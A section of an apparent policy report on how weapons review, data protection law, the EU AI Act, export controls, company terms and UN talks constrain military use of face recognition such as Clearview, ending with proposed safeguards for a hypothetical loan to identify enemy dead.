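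## Rules and controls for identification tools in war

An agency's promise to use face search only for victims of war means little unless somebody outside the agency can enforce it. Several bodies of law apply in part, but lawmakers wrote them mainly for weapons, companies in peacetime or the police, so they often do not cover an army that identifies the dead or screens travellers.

### Weapons review

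Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. It can then reject the item or attach conditions to its use. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that the reviewer must apply every rule of international law that binds the state, not only international humanitarian law. This helps when reviewing identification tools because the right to privacy comes mainly from human rights law.

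Lawyers disagree about whether a database or search tool needs a review. Zwanenburg thinks it probably does not. He defines means of warfare as weapons, weapon systems or platforms used for attack, and methods as ways of using them or of otherwise conducting hostilities. In his view, biometrics cannot injure anyone and only supports attacks by other means. As of 2021 he knew of no state that had reviewed biometrics under Article 36. He accepts that a new weapon enhanced by biometrics needs a review, so a drone that fires on a face match would need one, but the same software on an analyst's laptop would not.

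*The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controlling military AI, argues that an automatic target recognition program functions as a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile, a drone or a data centre. Southey wants states to review face recognition and watchlist software when they use it for targeting. The reviewer would define the lawful uses, for example by allowing soldiers to confirm one person's identity but not to search a whole population.

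One of the definitions that Zwanenburg quotes supports Southey, because it counts the choice of targets as part of a method of warfare. Under that definition, an army that chooses whom to attack by searching faces has adopted a method of warfare. The gallery itself is only a file and does not need a legal review, but using it to select people for attack does. Otherwise an army could avoid a review by having a commander repeat what the software found. This reading does not extend to a morgue, and probably not to an ordinary checkpoint, since nobody there is choosing targets.

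States enforce Article 36 on themselves. More than 170 have joined the Protocol, but Buchan quotes a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined, though both review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Buchan argues that all states must review new weapons before fielding them, because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to ensure respect for IHL. He considers this duty narrower than Article 36 because it starts later and does not cover other branches of international law.

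Article 36 does not require a state to publish its reviews, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a review has blocked or restricted an identification tool. Reviewers also need good test results. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground.

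A further problem with face search is that an operator can change the threshold or enlarge the gallery in a few minutes. Israeli officers said they lowered Lavender's threshold when targets ran short. A review that approved a program at one threshold would not cover its use at a lower one. To be of much use, an approval would have to set a minimum threshold, a maximum gallery size and a standard of image quality, and require a new review if the army changed any of them.

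### Data protection law and Clearview

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to biometric data that can identify a person. National regulators enforce it with fines and orders. It largely leaves out armed forces, because it excludes activities that member states control themselves, such as national security. It also does not protect data about the dead, but most people in a gallery like Clearview's are alive, and regulators have acted on their behalf.

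Regulators have therefore pursued Clearview AI, the company that built the gallery. EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice from the board of European regulators, describes a fine of €30.5 million in May 2024. The Dutch authority found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data of people in the Netherlands, had not informed them adequately and had ignored two people's requests to see their data. It also issued four orders, with further penalties if the violations continued. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reports that those penalties could exceed €5 million and that the company's chief legal officer called the decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable".

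So far he has been right about enforcement. noyb, an Austrian privacy group that has filed complaints against the firm, counts roughly €100 million in fines from the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities. It reports that Clearview neither challenged these decisions nor obeyed them. Despite the fines, the company now claims more than 60 billion photographs, up from about 40 billion in late 2023.

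Regulators can put more pressure on people and organizations within their reach than on companies abroad. Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024) reported that the Dutch authority had also banned the use of Clearview. A Dutch police force is based and funded in the country, so it has more reason to obey than a company in the United States. noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the firm and its managers, who could face prison if prosecutors take up the case and win. A manager who wants to travel to Europe may take the risk of prison more seriously than a fine on the company.

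American law has not settled the matter either. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a federal appeals court vacated a settlement between Clearview and people who accused it of misusing their photographs. The judges objected that no representative of the nationwide group had signalled agreement to a deal with such "meager" benefits.

#### The British case

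In May 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. The GDPR, which Britain copied into its own law, covers a company based abroad if it offers goods or services to people in the country or monitors their behaviour. Clearview contested the decision, arguing that the regulator had no power over the company.

In October 2023 a lower tribunal agreed with Clearview. According to *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, a note from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, the tribunal held that the company was within the regulation's territorial reach but that its activities were outside the regulation's subject matter, because it sells to foreign police and security agencies.

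The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records that the regulator won on three of its four grounds. The tribunal's summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), explains that the exclusion covers activities that states have reserved to themselves. A private supplier does not qualify merely because its customers carry out state functions. The judges also held that a company can monitor behaviour by automatically collecting and sorting data for later use, even if no person is watching. The regulation also applies to a company whose processing is related to monitoring by someone else, such as its customers.

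The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal in the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*, confirms that the appeal concerns how far the GDPR applies outside Europe. No ruling had appeared by early December. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the arguments, but he had to rely for Clearview's side on a document written by Privacy International, a campaign group opposing the company in the case.

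On that account, Clearview loses if the court finds the company itself monitors people in Britain. If the court finds that only its customers do, Clearview can still argue that its own work is unrelated to their monitoring, or that serving foreign states puts the work outside the regulation. Privacy International answers that only governments can claim the protection due to governments. Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities.

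If Clearview lost, armies could still search faces. The case would return to the lower tribunal, which would decide whether the fine and the order were justified. The order concerns only people in Britain, so Ukraine could go on searching for Russian soldiers. If Clearview won and the court accepted the argument about foreign customers, a firm could build a gallery that included British faces for foreign armies, and the British regulator could do nothing as long as the firm stayed abroad and sold only to states.

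### The EU AI Act and the search for missing people

The EU's AI Act of 2024 generally forbids police to use live face recognition in public places, but it makes a humanitarian exception for finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Police may also use it to prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of serious crimes listed in the Act. Every permitted use must be strictly necessary.

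Negri and colleagues report that the 2021 proposal allowed targeted searches for victims of crime and generally required prior authorisation from a court or another authority. The final Act keeps the authorisation requirement, lets police search only for specific people, and requires a national law that permits the practice.

The exception does not make the search less intrusive for anyone else. To find one missing girl in a railway station, the cameras must process every face that passes, just as they would to find a bank robber. The benefit differs, because finding a girl in danger may be a better reason to scan a crowd than finding a robber. The Act sensibly requires a judge or an independent authority to weigh each case, so a person being missing is not enough on its own to justify a search.

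Stating a purpose also makes people more willing to accept the cameras. Negri and colleagues cite a study by Seng and others in which 314 participants rated 35 uses of face recognition. Participants were more comfortable with tracking people at a public event when the description gave public safety and law enforcement as the purpose than when it gave none. The study did not test a humanitarian purpose, so it only indirectly supports the view that humanitarian uses make people more accepting of surveillance.

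The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble adds that the Act covers a military system used, even temporarily, for civilian, humanitarian or police work. An EU army that lent its face search software to a civilian agency after an earthquake would therefore have to comply. It is less clear whether the Act applies when an army uses the software to identify enemy dead, which is a humanitarian duty but also part of running a war. A civilian forensic laboratory doing the same work would have a weaker claim to the military exclusion.

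The Act also bans AI systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage, which is how Clearview built its gallery. National authorities can impose large fines, but they will face the same obstacle as the data protection regulators. Clearview has not even appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires.

### Export control

European companies also sell face recognition, and the EU can control its export. Wernick (2023), in *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents*, explains that the EU revised its rules on dual-use goods in 2021, after governments had used European surveillance technology for repression during the Arab Spring. The rules now cover technology "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter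 may need a licence if the buyer could use the technology for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or IHL. Member states' authorities decide whether to grant the licence.

This is the only European control that expressly mentions the law of war, but its definition requires surveillance to be covert, which fits military identification badly. A camera at a turnstile is in plain view, so a seller can argue that it is not covert. A program that secretly searches photographs from social networks fits the definition better, because it extracts data from information systems. Wernick points out that people also change their behaviour when they know someone may be watching, so covert surveillance is not the only harmful kind.

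The control's effect is hard to measure because a firm that expects a refusal may never apply. Its reach depends on where the seller is, so it could restrict a sale by Cognitec in Germany or IDEMIA in France, but not one by Clearview in the United States or Corsight in Israel. If the software stays on the seller's servers and the customer only sends photographs to it, the seller may argue that it has exported nothing.

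Wernick also concludes that, in most cases, patent offices should not try to help by refusing patents on surveillance technology. European examiners cannot refuse a patent just because somebody might abuse the invention if it also has acceptable uses. A face search, for example, can be used to find missing children. She adds that patents require companies to disclose how their surveillance works, which lets the public examine it.

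### Company terms

A supplier can restrict its customers by contract, even where no public law does. Clearview requires a case number for each search and can close an agency's account. Amazon only recommends a threshold. The Jerusalem Post reported that Amazon says it has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud.

Clearview runs a finished search service and can keep a record of every query, while Amazon sells general tools that customers build into their own systems. Many customers, including hospitals and human rights groups, want a cloud provider that does not look at their data. But a provider can limit a tool without watching how customers use it. For example, Amazon could refuse to give armed forces and police accounts any face match below the 99 per cent threshold it recommends. These customers could still ignore a good match or act on one without checking it, but they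 could not lower the threshold to get more names.

A company's terms of use cannot restrain a customer that can go elsewhere. Face recognition is easier to replace than most military technology, since several firms sell it and armies can train their own programs. An army that expects a supplier to object will try to own its software and servers. The Jerusalem Post reports that Erez Askal, Israel's AI chief, warned in November 2026 about relying on foreign AI companies and called for independent data centres.

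Companies also write these terms and can change them. A firm that wants a contract has a reason to interpret its rules loosely, and the people in the gallery have no right to enforce them. Terms are most useful if the company commits to them publicly, because journalists and shareholders can then compare its conduct with its promise.

### Talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. Midway through the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states in favor of legally binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference decides by consensus, so one state can block an agreement.

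Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says experts will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the text should be binding.

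Even a binding text might do little to regulate identification tools, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human operation. A drone that fires on a face match would fit that description, but a program that gives a commander a list of names would not, because a person still orders the attack. The use of identification tools at checkpoints and in morgues is even further outside the scope of the talks.

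A separate UN process deals with military AI more generally. The ICRC defines this field to include surveillance, intelligence analysis and decision-support systems, which covers most of the identification tools that armies use. The ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* lists systems that recommend whom to detain among the applications that pose significant risks. In its submission to the UN, WILPF (2025), a women's peace organisation, raised the effects of military AI on privacy and personal data.

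The United Nations process on military AI has only collected and exchanged views. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarises states' submissions but does not commit any state to a position. Governments and other organisations then met for informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. States have not agreed any binding rule on military biometrics through this process, so an army deciding whether it may enrol a population still has to interpret the Geneva Conventions and human rights law.

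### Proposed safeguards

Critics of face recognition in war have proposed safeguards that donors, suppliers or armies could adopt without a new treaty. Southey designed most of hers for aid sites, but they also apply to other humanitarian identification work. None protects people in every situation, and some conflict with each other.

**Separate custody** means keeping humanitarian data away from security systems, with a record of who may open it. This stops casual reuse, because a soldier at a turnstile cannot look up a family that asked for help in finding a son. It works only if a different organisation holds the data, because an official in a ministry that held both sets of data could have them combined with a single order. It offers little protection against an enemy who captures both sets, as the Afghan judges had reason to fear.

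**A ban on transfer to armed parties** gives an agency a clear reason to refuse a request. The ban has to apply to every later holder of the data, since Myanmar got the Rohingya refugees' details from Bangladesh, not UNHCR. A government can also override a contract by law, and an agency may then have to hand over the data or leave the country.

The ban on sharing identification results with armed parties needs an exception for the dead, because an army has to report the names of enemy dead to their own country, which is an armed party. The exception can be limited to confirmed identities sent through the ICRC's Central Tracing Agency. It need not cover photographs of people who only resembled the dead person.

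**Fixed deletion dates** give the best protection against capture, because an enemy cannot search deleted files. If the profiles on the American scanners that the Taliban seized had expired automatically after a few weeks, the devices would have been nearly useless even if nobody had time to wipe them. But an army would also lose old records that can still be useful, such as the DNA sample that confirmed al-Baghdadi's death.

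Searches for missing people also need records that last for decades, so a single deletion date cannot suit every record. An army could delete a traveller's scan the same day if it matches nobody, and delete the list of lookalikes for a dead soldier once investigators have confirmed his name. It would keep the record of an unidentified body until someone identifies it. Southey asks for "provable deletion", which is hard to achieve because an engineer can show that a disk is blank but not that nobody copied it beforehand.

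**A written finding of necessity** requires officials to explain their choice before they collect anything. In Southey's version, it must describe the specific risk and why methods without biometrics would not solve it. It must also limit collection to the minimum data and retention to the shortest possible time, and set a date when the permission ends. The end date may be the most useful part, because if Ukraine had approved Clearview for six months in March 2022, officials would have had to separately justify using it for drug cases and administrative offences when they renewed the permission.

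Because the agency writes its own finding, it can define the purpose as broadly as the US Interior Department did for Clearview. Someone outside the agency should be able to reject the finding, as a judge can under the AI Act. In an active war, review by a parliamentary committee or an inspector with security clearance may be the strongest practical check.

**Independent audit** checks whether users kept to the rules, without reading every record. If an agency has run 5,000 searches and 100 of them (2 per cent) had an improper purpose, an auditor who checks 200 at random has about a 2 per cent chance of missing all the improper ones (0.98 to the power of 200). This assumes that the auditor can tell an improper search from a proper one, which requires the case files as well as the log. Auditors also cannot catch anything that the rules allow.

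Southey wants donors to release money in stages, as projects pass their audits. She thinks the existing code of conduct for private security companies is poorly suited to this work, because the association that oversees it can only withdraw certification or damage a firm's reputation. The code's definition of security services may also not cover biometric enrolment. Withholding payment would probably influence a contractor more than those penalties, but it would not affect an army that pays for its own system.

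**Custody by a neutral body** would put the data where neither side can order its release. The ICRC is the obvious candidate, since it already passes on the names of prisoners and the dead. But both sides would have to trust it and send it records, and a government that hides its losses has little reason to send them. A neutral custodian also becomes a target. In January 2022 the ICRC disclosed that hackers had accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 people on its servers, many of them separated from their families by war. Under its own biometrics policy, the ICRC avoids keeping a central database of aid recipients because it could become such a target.

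*AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Article 36, a British organisation named after the rule on weapons review, argues that people have a right to refuse the use of their personal data in military targeting systems. It also argues that states should disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm these have caused. A resident of Gaza could hardly exercise the right to refuse by writing to the Israeli army, since he would have to identify himself to it. The right would be more practical against companies, which could be required to ask people before supplying their photographs for military use.

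### A face search lent to name the enemy's dead

Suppose a foreign company lends a state at war a face search tool, free of charge, solely for the humanitarian purpose of identifying enemy soldiers the state's forces have killed. Clearview's offer to Ukraine was very similar but also had other purposes. Existing rules would hardly affect the loan.

| Control | Effect on the loan |
|---|---|
| Weapons review | None, because naming the dead is not a means or method of warfare |
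| Data protection law | Regulators can act against the company over living people in its gallery, but not against a foreign army |
| EU AI Act | Bans building a gallery by untargeted scraping, but does not bind an army outside the EU |
| EU export control | Applies only if the company exports from the EU, the tool counts as covert surveillance technology and the authorities fear abuse |
| Company terms | Whatever the company writes into the loan and can check |
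| UN talks | None so far |

The safeguards would therefore have to come from the loan agreement. The written finding would limit searches to bodies that the state could not identify from discs, documents or fingerprints, and would expire after six months. The accounts would go to a civilian forensic service, not to the army or the intelligence services. An examiner would have to enter the body's morgue number, the place of recovery and the other evidence collected before the tool accepted a photograph.

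These entries would make an audit fairly easy. An inspector could compare the number of searches with the number of bodies and visit the morgue to check a sample of the photographs. The company could also report how many searches involved a corpse, a number that remains unknown for Ukraine.

The forensic service would release only confirmed names, through the national information bureau and the Central Tracing Agency. If the enemy government refused to inform the families, the service could write to them privately, without photographs. It would delete the lists of lookalikes once it had confirmed a name, and the company would delete the uploaded pictures.

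Neutral custody would be better than this arrangement if there were time to set it up. The ICRC could hold a small gallery of photographs sent in by soldiers' families and run the searches itself, so that neither army saw the other's pictures. The ICRC would need quick access to the morgues and families willing to take part. A state could start with the loan and move to the neutral gallery once the gallery was ready.

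Several risks would remain even if everyone obeyed the agreement. Nobody knows how often the software is wrong about the dead, so the service would have to confirm each name by other evidence, and its backlog might grow. A search of 60 billion photographs would return about 600 wrong faces at the false match rate in the London street test. Examiners would see the names and social media pages of living strangers who resembled the dead person. A smaller gallery would reduce this intrusion but would identify fewer of the dead.

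An examiner could also cheat by attaching a prisoner's photograph to a real morgue number. The inspector's sample would reveal this if it happened often, but could miss a few searches for important prisoners. The company could reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve each search, one of them from outside the forensic service.

The greatest remaining risk is that the state changes the agreement. After a bombing in the capital, its government may ask the company to open the same accounts for a search for the attackers, and few companies or allied governments would refuse. The request might be justified. The agreement could require a new written finding, separate accounts and a new end date for that purpose, so that the search did not take over the forensic service's access. But it cannot prevent officials from using what they have learned about how well the software works and how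 to search with it, and they could buy a similar tool from another supplier without the conditions.
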